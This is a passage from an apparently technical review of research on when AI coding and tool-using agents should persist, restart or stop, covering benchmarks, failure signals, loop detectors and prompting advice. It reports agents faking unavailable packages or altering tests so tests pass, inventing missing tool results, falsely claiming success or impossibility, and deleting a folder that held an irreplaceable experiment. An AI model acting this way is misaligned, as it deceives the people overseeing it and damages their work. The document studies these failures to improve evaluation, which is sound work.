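The comparison with AI judges has a more serious problem. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a rule based on V would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. For a restart at step 0, that would require correctly predicting, before the first action, which runs will fail. The judges, however, lost credit for every successful run in which they claimed to find a mistake, and the two newest judges did so in 8 of 10.

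Restarting failed runs where those two judges pointed would have succeeded 32% of the time. Restarting them at the measured points would have succeeded 29% of the time, partly because 17 runs had no such point and so stayed failures. If the judges had also been exempt from restarting successful runs, they would have looked about as good as the measurements. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms can cancel the benefit of restarting, but not that the judges chose worse places to restart.

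A fair comparison would also need curves for successful runs. Without them, the experiment can show that an agent carried on too long, but not how often a given rule would stop a run that would have succeeded. The comparison based on real restarts (39% against 26%) doesn't rely on the exemption, so it is stronger evidence than the 57% against 44%, although the luck at step 0 affects it too.

Restarting at the measured point raised expected success by 13 percentage points for the main agent, which solved 68% of its runs, but by only 5 points for the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34%. More than half of Qwen3.5-9B's continued attempts ran out of steps, which makes it harder to tell whether they failed because of a bad approach or a short budget.

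### The price of a curve

Each curve took about 331 continued attempts, or 15,576 for the main agent's 47 runs. About 55 per curve served only to check the judges' labels. Skipping the extra attempts around the largest drop would reduce the number per curve to about 147, but in simulations the method then found the exact step only 16% of the time. No harness could do this during a live task. The method is better suited to building a test once from saved states that evaluators can reuse, although they would have to measure V and R again for each new agent.

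The results come from two related models, one harness and one kind of task, and the main agent's curves cover only 18 tasks. Both models are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026. Some of the late drops reflect the shrinking step budget more than the agent's choices. When the researchers gave the agent all 100 steps from every saved state in ten of the runs, the largest drop moved later in four of those runs.

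### Marking the first mistake

Having someone read the run and mark the first mistake is much cheaper. All the AI judging in the study by Shen and colleagues cost $53. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and biology. They turned some of these runs into a benchmark called Traverse, which tests whether models can find the same mistakes.

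Traverse defines a mistake as a step where the agent commits to something rather than just reading, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it leads away from any route that could still solve the task. Two people labelled each run separately. Their agreement on the step was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

AI judges did much worse. The best of six found the exact step in 27% of failed software-engineering runs and 32% of failed command-line runs. When answers within three steps counted as correct, the best results rose to about half.

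But even a perfect label may not show where an agent should have turned back. Of the 2,518 runs, 343 succeeded despite a marked mistake, and 588 failed without a step that the annotators could identify as the first mistake. The second group resembles the gradual failures in the V-curves.

Shen and colleagues tested this by measuring V just before and just after the steps that AI judges had marked under the Traverse rules. V did not drop at 64 of the 95 steps. In the Matplotlib run, the agent's chances had collapsed at step 6, but three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis, and a fourth chose step 49, a test that passed. A human annotator had the same difficulty, with no drop at 5 of the 10 marked steps that the researchers measured.

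The figure of 64 probably overstates the problem. Most drops in a gradual failure are small, and with 16 attempts on each side, a small drop can easily look like no drop. The two methods also measure different things. An agent may make a reasonable choice that turns out fatal, which lowers V but isn't a mistake under the Traverse rules. Labels are better for judging the quality of an agent's reasoning, and V for deciding whether to restart it.

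Labels are an especially poor way to detect premature abandonment. Rahman and colleagues listed 88 types of mistake, including dropping a correct or promising path out of self-doubt. Their AI judges sorted 6,967 mistakes and put none in that category. They did find agents that gave up too early, but a reader can recognise this when an agent simply quits. When an agent switches to another approach instead, the log contains no evidence that the first one would have worked.

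An agent's admission of a mistake isn't a good measure of turning back either. In software engineering, agents went on to solve 76% of tasks after a first mistake, whether or not they noticed it. In command-line work, they solved 18% if they noticed the mistake and 16% if they didn't.

The labels can still be useful. Rahman and colleagues used them to train Scout, a small model that checks each step of a run. When Scout picked the best of several finished attempts, success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. These results show that Scout can recognise a good run, but they don't show that it can tell an agent when to turn back, because every attempt had already finished.

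### Breaking a tool on purpose

An evaluator can avoid much of the measuring by causing the failure. If a test disables a tool at a known step, the evaluator knows when the approach stopped working and which routes are left.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 shopping-related tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent has to search for as it works. When an agent looks for a tool to check a refund, for example, the test may supply one that returns an error, one that gives the refund status as "tuna", or one that checks the order instead. There is always at least one way left to complete the task.

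GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when no routes were blocked, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. Nonsense output with no error message hurt performance more than open errors or misleading tools did.

In failed runs where nothing was blocked, four models made 78% of their unproductive calls after they had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. In about 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took an unproductive step and never made progress again.

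The researchers also tried telling agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer. Even with several such reminders, most models improved by less than 5 percentage points, so quitting early was not the main problem. But PlanBench-XL can't show whether an agent knows when to quit, because a route always exists and an agent loses nothing by continuing.

### Tasks where the right answer is to stop

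*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in its benchmark, ToolMaze. Some of the tool failures it simulates are temporary, so the agent should try again. Others are permanent, and the agent should switch to another tool if one exists. If none exists, it should stop and report which step failed, and the benchmark counts that as a success.

The researchers ran each model with ordinary instructions and with a warning that tools might fail. The warning also told the agent to stop and report if no available approach could complete a step. The table shows success rates for three of the models when a tool failed permanently and returned an open error.

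| Model | No alternative, ordinary | No alternative, warned | Substitute available, ordinary | Substitute available, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 21% | 55% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5% | 39% | 68% | 75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3% | 16% | 67% | 69% |

With ordinary instructions, these agents usually managed to switch tools but almost never stopped correctly. This may be partly because those instructions told them to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping. The warning helped with both kinds of fault, so it did more than make these three models quit more often.

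GPT-5.5's results are more ambiguous. With the warning, it responded correctly to 86% of the permanent open faults that had no alternative. But on tasks where the alternative was a different chain of several tools, its recovery rate fell from 11% to 5%, a difference of about six tasks that could be due to chance. An agent that had only learned to stop more often would produce the same pattern, and a test with only impossible tasks would show only an improvement.

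ToolMaze also measures how inefficiently an agent recovers. If an agent needed at least four calls to finish after the fault and used eight, it scores 0.5. Any failure scores 1, whether the agent gave up at once or wasted twenty calls first. The average therefore mixes lateness with failure, and a developer interested in timing needs to separate the two.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) similarly measures whether an agent's response to a fault matches what is still solvable. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) looks at whether the agent's next action after a failed call is to retry, fix or stop. These actions are easy to count, but switching quickly isn't always right. In the tool-failure benchmark by Tian and colleagues, models that tended to switch tools right after the first failure had only middling accuracy.

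All these tests interrupt a plan that would otherwise have worked. In the installation example, nothing breaks partway through, because the plan was wrong from the start. An evaluator could cover that case by preparing three versions of the task that begin with the same error message:

- Python 3.11 is available, and the agent should switch to it.
- The missing module is the only problem, and one more fix completes the installation properly.
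- The employer forbids other versions of Python, the library can't work on 3.12, and the agent should say so.

An agent that reacts only to the error message will do the same thing in all three cases and get at least one wrong, so an agent has to investigate to do well.

### A scorecard for timing

Four measures would cover most of what a pass rate leaves out.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
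| Delay past the restart point | The number of steps between the restart point and the agent's change of approach, or the end of the run if it never changes |
| Premature abandonment rate | Among runs where continuing was clearly better, the share in which the agent dropped its approach |
| Success at a fixed budget | The share of solvable tasks finished within a set number of steps, counting the steps used on abandoned approaches |
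| Accuracy of the final report | The share of runs in which the closing message matches what actually happened |

Premature abandonment is the hardest to measure. Shen and colleagues' estimate of V includes the chance that the agent will change its mind later, so it isn't quite the value of sticking with an approach. An evaluator can get closer to that value by resuming the agent many times from the step just before it switched. If 10 of 20 copies switch and 4 of them succeed, while 8 of the 10 that stay succeed, switching was probably a mistake. If every copy switches, the evaluator can instruct some to stay with the original approach.

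For the final report, the evaluator should compare the agent's claims with known facts wherever possible. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which tools fail and agents sometimes invent the missing results. Agreement between two AI judges was only 0.58 when they sorted the agents' behaviour into categories, but 0.91 when they compared answers with the correct ones.

The check should also cover damage that the agent doesn't mention. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

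#### Two agents with the same pass rate

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, with 100 steps for each task. Their first approach is wrong in tasks 1 to 4 and sound in tasks 5 to 8. Tasks 9 and 10 are impossible. For simplicity, both agents have the same restart points.

| Task | Right move | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn back at step 20 | Turned back at step 70 and failed | Turned back at step 22 and finished |
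| 2 | Turn back at step 30 | Turned back at step 80 and failed | Turned back at step 34 and finished |
| 3 | Turn back at step 10 | Turned back at step 40 and finished | Turned back at step 12 and finished |
| 4 | Turn back at step 25 | Never turned back and failed | Turned back at step 27 and finished |
| 5 to 8 | Keep going | Kept going and finished all four | Dropped the approach in three and finished only the fourth |
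| 9 and 10 | Stop and report | Used all 100 steps on each | Stopped by step 20 on each |

Agent A also falsely reported success on tasks 2, 4 and 9. Agent B falsely told the user that two of the tasks it had abandoned were impossible. Their scores are below.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average delay past the restart point | 51 steps | 2.5 steps |
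| Premature abandonment | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Solvable tasks finished within 100 steps | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Accurate final reports | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A rule that makes agents stop sooner would probably help Agent A and harm Agent B. Testing this would take many more runs, since an observed rate of 3 out of 4 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

The tie also depends on the test having equal numbers of sound and wrong first approaches. Agent A finishes every task when its first approach is sound but only a quarter when it is wrong, and Agent B does the reverse. If the first approach is sound on 80% of a developer's solvable tasks, Agent A would finish 85% of them and Agent B 40%. If it is sound on only 20%, the figures swap. An evaluator should therefore report results for the two groups separately so developers can weight them to match their own work.

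## Effort, workarounds and departures from the usual path as warning signs

During a live task, a harness can't measure V, the chance of success if the agent continues. It has to assess the approach from the run so far, including the agent's effort, its choice of tools and versions, and the fixes it has accumulated. By Bayes' rule, any of these is a useful warning only if it appears more often when the plan is wrong than when the task is merely hard.

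### Longer runs and harder tasks

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found this for three coding agents fixing real bugs from SWE-bench. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) reports that these failures were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, then tests whether the extra length was really a sign of trouble.

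Researchers collected 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 bugs, once each. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But the result reversed when the researchers compared different agents on the same bug. On the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6.

Differences in difficulty can produce both results. In this invented example, one agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones.

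| Tasks | Successes | Average steps in a success | Failures | Average steps in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Hard | 30 | 60 | 70 | 54 |
| All | 120 | 30 | 80 | 49.5 |

Failed runs are 10% shorter than successful ones on both easy and hard tasks, but 65% longer overall, because most failures are on hard tasks and most successes are on easy ones. If every run took the average number of steps for its difficulty and outcome, a cutoff at 40 steps would stop all 30 successful runs on hard tasks and none of the failed runs on easy ones.

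The reversal comes from comparing different agents, and the better ones may be more thorough, so it doesn't show that a long run is a good sign. Agents that fixed more bugs also tended to wait longer before their first edit and to spend more of the run checking their work. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and bug, so they couldn't compare an agent's longer and shorter attempts at the same bug.

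In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 bugs four times, then ranked each model's four attempts at a bug by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off. Spending beyond a moderate level added little accuracy, but it wasn't a clear sign of failure either. The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so a run that costs double what another run on the same bug did is within the normal range.

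Some of the extra effort is harmless rechecking. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that making stronger models keep a written plan mainly removed redundant checks after an edit, with little change in accuracy.

Two runs of about the same length can also be very different. On one Django bug, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36, in the same harness. Claude reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

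Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a harness could detect agents that start editing too early. Across the 19 agents, those that spent a larger share of their first ten steps on edits tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.78). But each agent began in much the same way whatever the task, so this sign is probably more useful for identifying weak agents than for identifying an agent's bad runs.

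### Unexpected effort needs a forecast

An agent can tell that a task is taking unexpected effort only if someone made a forecast before the work began, because later estimates drift. Suppose the agent in the installation example first expects to need five commands. After the fifth it expects to need three more, and after the eighth another three. It could reach forty commands this way without ever exceeding its latest estimate by more than three. The overrun is obvious only when compared with the original five.

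Human judgements of difficulty are a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. Experts had estimated how long a professional developer would need to fix each bug in the study by Bai and colleagues. Of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% required more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

Agents aren't good at forecasting their own effort either. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and run preliminary commands before it estimated how many tokens it would need. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low. Two of the models used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task.

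With time, the error goes the other way, and agents usually overestimate how long they will need. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three recent agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs with no limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high for 83% of tasks and typically off by a factor of 3.8. The figures were 66% and 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra, and 63% and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports that estimates made before multi-step tasks were off by a factor of 5 to 10, whether or not the agent then succeeded.

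One possible reason for the difference is that an agent's model rereads the growing history at every step. This adds a huge number of input tokens, which agents underestimate most, but relatively little time. The studies also used different models and tasks.

An alarm set at an agent's token forecast would go off on many ordinary runs, while one set at GPT-5.6 Sol's time forecast would typically not go off until the task had run about three times as long as normal. A developer can correct a consistent bias by comparing past forecasts with results, but individual forecasts will still miss by varying amounts.

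A separate forecaster can do better, though mostly after the run has started. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained a statistical model on records of past runs. Its average error was about 2% worse than the best alternative's before a run began, but its forecasts of the remaining tokens were about 28% better as the run proceeded.

Its starting forecasts did have more reliable ranges. On repeated runs of the same tasks, the ranges were meant to contain the true total 90% of the time and did so 82% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own ranges.

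An updated forecast is useful for deciding whether the remaining budget is enough, but it is a bad baseline for judging whether a run is taking longer than expected. When a run is struggling, a good forecaster will predict that it will be long, and the run will then match the prediction. A harness should therefore keep the first forecast and use it to detect overruns.

#### When an agent says the task is impossible

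Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at every turn how much more budget the task would need, or whether it had become impossible. The four settings were box-pushing puzzles, web-style search, bug fixing and running a warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining budget needed more often than they overestimated it.

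The models also recognised failure late. In runs that failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. They became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

On runs that went on to succeed, only 2.2% to 6.6% of a model's answers called the task impossible. But each run gives the model many chances to be wrong, so stopping at the first such answer would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It would also have ended 37% to 58% of the failed runs early, depending on the model.

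### Departures from the usual tools

An agent can also be compared with others that have completed the same task. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) did this with Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software. Each of 22 models had attempted every task three times.

For each task, Lee defined the usual tools, C, as those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid comparing a model with itself, Lee left out runs by models from the same family. If T is the set of tools a run used, its similarity to the usual path is

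A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

This measure divides the number of tools in both sets by the number in at least one. It ignores the order of the calls and how often the agent called each tool.

One task was to create a milestone on GitHub. The usual set had three tools, which fetched structured data, wrote a file and declared the task done. A run that used all three and one other tool would score 3/4. A run that used only the first of them and one other would score 1/4. In Lee's example, a successful run took six steps. A failed run by the same model made the same first five choices, then switched to a tool that fetches web pages. It made 32 further calls outside the usual set and never wrote the file.

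Most differences were far smaller. Lee found 488 usable model–task pairs in which the model had both succeeded and failed at the task. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average for closeness to the usual path, but in about 40% of the pairs they were no closer to it than the failed runs.

Calls to unusual tools also came in streaks. They made up 18.1% of all calls, and were 22.7 percentage points more likely right after another unusual call than after a usual one.

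#### Do departures cause failure?

Lee argues that they do. Comparing runs of one model on one task does rule out two rival explanations, that some models are better and that some tasks are harder. In Lee's view, the remaining differences between runs come from the randomness with which a language model picks its words, which can't depend on which run will later succeed.

But that randomness affects everything in a run, not just the choice of tools. An agent might form a wrong belief early on that leads it to use unusual tools and also makes it fail. Forcing it back to the usual tools wouldn't correct the belief. Lee concedes that some unobserved difference between runs could explain the result.

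Failure can also lower the score directly. The usual set often includes a tool for the final step, such as writing the file, and a run that fails before that step never uses it. The timing fits this explanation, as the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero through the first half of the run, 0.015 at the three-quarter mark and 0.039 at the end. The final figure is below 0.060 because this analysis used a somewhat different sample. Lee interprets the same pattern as gradual drift, and these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

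The streaks are also ambiguous. An agent that opens a long document with an unusual tool may need five calls to read it, so one decision can produce a streak. Streaks were nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points).

Lee proposes an experiment that could settle the question but hasn't done it. It would involve copying a run partway through and steering one copy back towards the usual tools.

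Lee also estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate comes from a statistical model, and no runs were actually restarted. It assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful ones did, and that this would make them succeed.

The estimate also doesn't account for the budget, since an agent that starts again after three quarters of a run may need almost a whole extra run to finish. It covers only tasks that the model sometimes solves, and a developer facing a new task doesn't know whether it is one of them. In 65% of all model–task pairs, the model failed all three times.

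### Unsupported setups

An unusual path is different from an unsupported setup. Lee's score uses only tool names, so an agent that installs a program from the command line gets the same score with Python 3.11 as with 3.12. The score would therefore have missed the main mistake in the installation example. Conversely, an agent that uses the makers' official container image when most others install the program by hand is taking an unusual but fully supported route.

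The harness can detect an unsupported setup from the documentation, without records of other runs, so it can issue a warning even on a task no agent has attempted.

It is unclear how often that alarm would be right. None of these studies ran the same tasks inside and outside the documented version limits and compared the success rates, which would be the direct test. RepoLaunch's failed builds show that a wrong base image can make a build fail, but they don't show how many agents ignored a version limit and succeeded anyway.

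*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* examines an extreme case, in which no proper setup was possible. The study used small repositories that required a package the agent couldn't obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server, so the tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests.

With ordinary instructions, that happened in all 16 runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and all 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna. When the agent was given a control repository that it could set up properly, it did so every time. A homemade replacement for a required package was therefore a near-perfect warning sign in these tests, partly because the study included no task where writing one would have been legitimate.

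### Signs of stacked workarounds

A log doesn't record workaround depth, the number of fixes that rest on one another. A harness has to look for traces that workarounds leave behind:

- **Stacked patches:** the agent edits the same file again and again, or edits its own earlier fixes.
- **Pinned versions:** it forces an old release of a package to get past a conflict.
- **Suppressed errors:** it catches and discards an error, skips a failing test or turns off a check.
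- **Stubs:** it writes a stand-in for a component that it couldn't install or get to work.

The harness shouldn't rely on the agent to report these warning signs. In the fabrication study, some agents had an explicit rule against writing replacements for missing packages. One of them mentioned the rule and then created a fake package anyway, explaining, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

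#### Repeated edits and long repairs

Repeated edits are the warning sign with the most evidence. Bai and colleagues found that when a model attempted the same bug several times, it repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more in the expensive attempts. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that 10 of 32 reviews of coding runs described loops of failed patches or destructive edits. Neither result shows that repeated edits predict failure. In the first study, accuracy levelled off as costs rose, so the edits were a clearer sign of expense than of a wrong plan.

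*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. An AI model labeled the runs, and people checked and corrected its labels. One label marked the step after which the agent never got back on course. In 24% of the failures, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, though the individual repairs were often plausible. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after the marked step.

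Successful recoveries from an error took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. The researchers suggest that an agent should stop repairing once it has gone well past the usual length of a successful recovery.

Part of that gap is expected, because a successful repair ends when it works, while a failed one can continue until the agent gives up or the harness stops it. A developer deciding whether to stop a repair after 8 steps would need to know how often repairs that have already taken that long go on to succeed. Needing a repair is weak evidence that a run will fail, since 71% of the successful runs also recovered from at least one error.

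#### Complicated fixes for simple problems

A fix can also look too elaborate for the problem. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a Django bug that gave some values the wrong type. One agent solved it with a small change to how the values convert to text and numbers. Another tried to alter how Python builds the classes involved, and a third made increasingly complex changes to the database code. Neither reached the cause. The researchers picked the case from bugs that only one of the agents had solved, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

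Mehtiyev and Assunção found a similar problem in 12 bugs that none of their 19 agents fixed, although each could be fixed by changing at most ten lines in one file. In 10 of the 12, the best agent's patch changed the wrong level of the program, often treating a symptom instead of the cause. One bug made Matplotlib save figures at twice the correct resolution on some screens. The correct fix changed three lines in the code that saves a figure, but the agent edited four files that handle displays.

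These patches ran and passed the agents' own tests. An agent can therefore follow a wrong plan without hitting repeated obstacles, and counting workarounds won't detect that the plan is wrong.

#### Stubs, pins and suppressed errors

Stubs and mocks (stand-ins for real components, often used in tests) are too common to be a warning sign on their own. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of coding agents' changes to tests add mocks, compared with 26% of other changes to tests. A stand-in becomes a warning sign when it replaces something the user needs. For example, a mock payment service is normal in a test but not in a finished shop, which has to take real payments.

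Developers also routinely pin versions to make builds repeatable. A pin is more suspicious if the agent added it only after an installation failed. Even one suppressed error deserves attention, because suppressing it can hide evidence that the result is wrong.

None of these studies counted how many workarounds were built on earlier ones, or tested whether success falls as the chain grows. It is plausible that a long chain points to a wrong plan, but the evidence so far consists of cases such as OneDev's sign-out bug and these indirect signs.

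A direct test would use saved states from the same tasks with one, two and three dependent workarounds, and the same budget left in each. The evaluator would measure V from each state to see whether it falls as the number of dependent workarounds rises. The test would also need states with the same numbers of unrelated workarounds. Otherwise, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a fall in V came from the dependence between workarounds or only from the number of obstacles.

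In a single run, the agent can undo the earliest workaround, make a different choice at that point and see whether the later obstacles disappear. In the installation example, it would try Python 3.11.

### Early losses and late signs

Lee's successful and failed runs became distinguishable only about three quarters of the way through, but in the bug fixes replayed by Shen and colleagues, the largest drop in V came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. These results seem to conflict, because an agent can hardly lose its chance of success before it has done anything different from a successful run.

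An early mistake can decide the outcome without affecting which tools an agent uses at first, because a wrong belief doesn't require unusual tools. An agent with the wrong explanation for a bug reads files, edits code and runs tests, just like an agent with the right one. Lee takes the late gap as evidence against the idea that one early mistake decides the outcome, but it shows only that the agents' choice of tools didn't differ much early on.

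Zhao and colleagues describe an agent building a website in a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong place using ordinary commands. The first visible error came at step 23, when the agent tried to record its work in the repository.

Their labels show the same delay across all the failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps. The median step was 7 for the decisive mistake, about 12 for the point after which the run didn't recover, and about 16 for the first visible sign of failure. The annotators knew how each run had ended, and a run's failure to recover doesn't prove that recovery was impossible. But the order fits both an early loss of V and a late change in behaviour.

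The studies also differ in their tasks and models, so nobody should expect the percentages to line up exactly.

When warning signs appear late, an agent can still save the rest of its budget, but it may have too little left for a fresh attempt. To catch a wrong plan early, it has to test its assumptions before they cause visible trouble. In 31% of the failed runs, the decisive mistake was acting on an unchecked assumption about the task or the machine. In the website example, a command that printed the current folder would have revealed the problem at step 3. In the installation example, the agent could have read the list of supported Python versions before running anything.

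### What each signal can show

The false alarms in this table are mostly based on judgement, because few studies have measured how often each signal appears in runs where the plan was sound.

| Signal | What it can show | Most likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Effort far beyond the first forecast | The task or the approach is harder than expected | A hard task with a sound plan, or a forecast that was too low |
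| The agent calls the task impossible | The agent has found a serious obstacle, often late in the run | A temporary setback in a run that would have succeeded |
| Tools that successful runs rarely use | The agent may have lost its way, if other agents have solved the same task | A valid but less common route |
| Versions or settings outside the documented limits | A possible root cause, visible from the first command | A limit that is out of date or too strict |
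| Repeated edits to the same file | The agent may be treating symptoms or working from a wrong diagnosis | Normal refinement after tests |
| An old version pinned after a failure | Two parts of the setup conflict | A harmless pin that keeps the build repeatable |
| A suppressed error | The agent may have hidden evidence that the result is wrong | A known warning that doesn't affect the result |
| A stub for a required component | The task may only look finished | An ordinary mock used in a test |
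| A chain of fixes, each made necessary by the one before | One early choice may be causing all the obstacles | Old software that has no cleaner route |

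## Monitors, restarts and what to carry over

Once a warning sign appears, the harness can end the run, send the agent a message, start a fresh attempt or call a person. The simplest monitors count steps or repeated commands. More elaborate ones use a second model to judge whether the run is failing.

### Limits and repeat detectors

A cap on steps, time or money limits the loss from a bad run, but it also ends good runs that need more. One small open-source harness, whose code appears on docs.rs, stops its main loop after 200 iterations whatever the agent is doing. A retry limit is more selective because it applies only to an action that keeps failing, but an agent that has used up its retries can still move on to a workaround.

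Some harnesses also check for repetition. The OpenHands documentation gives exact thresholds, as do OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* and OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, which describes an optional feature of a toolkit for building agents.

| Harness or toolkit | What counts as being stuck | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The same action and result 4 times, the same action with an error 3 times, two action–result pairs alternating for 6 cycles, or 3 messages in a row without progress | Marks the agent as stuck and can halt the run |
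| OpenClaw | Identical calls in a row, whatever their results | Tells the model to change its approach at the 3rd call and ends the turn at the 20th |
| OpenRouter | Repeated tool calls or text | Observes at 2 repeats, blocks at 3 and stops at 6 |

OpenHands compares results as well as actions, so it doesn't flag an agent as stuck when it reruns the tests and gets a new result. OpenClaw doesn't compare results, so it has to exempt tools that wait or check progress. Its count also resets after any different call, so an agent alternating between two failing commands never triggers the monitor.

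An agent can also loop without repeating a command several times in a row. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had agents play puzzle games by clicking and dragging on a screen. In one game, the player slides a ball through a maze to paint every cell. When less than a fifth of the maze was left to paint, agents returned to an exact earlier position on 30% of their moves in failed attempts, compared with 6% in successful ones. A detector that compared states instead of commands could catch this.

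None of these detectors would have stopped the installation run, because pinning a release, patching a build file and discarding an error are three different actions with three different results. The problem they target is also becoming less common, since newer coding agents rarely get stuck repeating failed edits.

*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a looser detector at the software company LangChain. Some of the company's agents had tried small variations on the same broken approach ten times or more. The harness now counts edits to each file and, after a set number, suggests that the agent reconsider its approach. The agent can ignore the suggestion if it still judges the approach to be right.

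LangChain raised its agent's score on a set of command-line tasks from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model. But it also changed the agent's instructions, testing routine and reasoning settings, so the edit counter's share of the gain is unknown.

### Making the agent justify its plan

At a written checkpoint, the agent defends its approach in writing before continuing. OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex suggests keeping an execution plan in a file during long tasks. That file can preserve the agent's first forecast and its reasons for choosing the approach, so that at the checkpoint the agent can compare them with what has happened.

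In the installation example, the harness could pause the run at the third workaround and ask:

- Which earlier choice made all three workarounds necessary?
- What did the documentation recommend at that point?
- What would it take to change that choice now?
- Why is another fix more likely to work?

The first two questions lead directly to Python 3.12. Developers would have to test whether agents answer them honestly and correctly, and there is reason to doubt that they would. In another of the puzzle games, Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws between holes to release boards. If all the spare holes are full, no move is possible, but the game doesn't show this. Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 such dead ends. In 16 of them, it attributed at least one rejected move to a missed click or something similar. It got back to a playable board in only 8.

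The researchers then told the agent that the puzzle could not be completed from that position and that it needed to recover. The agent recovered in 23 of the 24 cases. On 12 solvable boards, where they truthfully told it that normal play could still succeed, it never restarted.

The agent therefore knew how to restart but often didn't realise that it should. If a checkpoint only prompts the agent to judge whether its plan is working, the agent may repeat the same wrong diagnosis. The checkpoint is more likely to help if the harness supplies a fact, such as the list of supported Python versions.

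### Prompts for persistence and for stopping

Developers can also use instructions to make an agent more or less ready to stop. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 included samples of both kinds. In one, the agent was told never to hand the task back because of uncertainty, but to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Another, for quick searches, usually limited the agent to two tool calls. The first would encourage the agent in the installation example to keep patching, and the second could end a sound run too early.

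OpenAI's advice on persistence has changed with its models. Its guide to GPT-5.1 put persistence first in its advice to developers moving from GPT-5. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends telling coding agents explicitly when to continue and when to ask for help. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and OpenAI warns that it may stop where the user expects it to make an assumption and persist. A prompt that kept one model from quitting too early could therefore make the next one persist too long, so developers need to retest it whenever they change models.

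Agents can also behave very differently when given the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues told every agent to complete all the levels of a game and gave it an hour. When agents could act only through the screen, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never quit early. GPT-5.6 Terra quit in all nine of its failed sessions, after a median of 17 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Luna quit in all ten of its failed sessions, after a median of 7 minutes.

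GPT-5.6 Terra lost its lead over Qwen3.8 Flash by quitting. After 15 minutes, Terra had completed 54% of the levels and Qwen only 32%, but Qwen kept playing and finished with 67%, ahead of Terra's 61%.

Another problem is that an instruction that defines only success leaves the agent no acceptable way to finish if the goal is impossible. OpenAI explains that Codex's goal mode uses the text of the goal as both the starting prompt and the test of whether the task is complete. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no other way to finish because their task required a research paper. A developer could add that reporting a specific, well-supported obstacle also counts as finishing.

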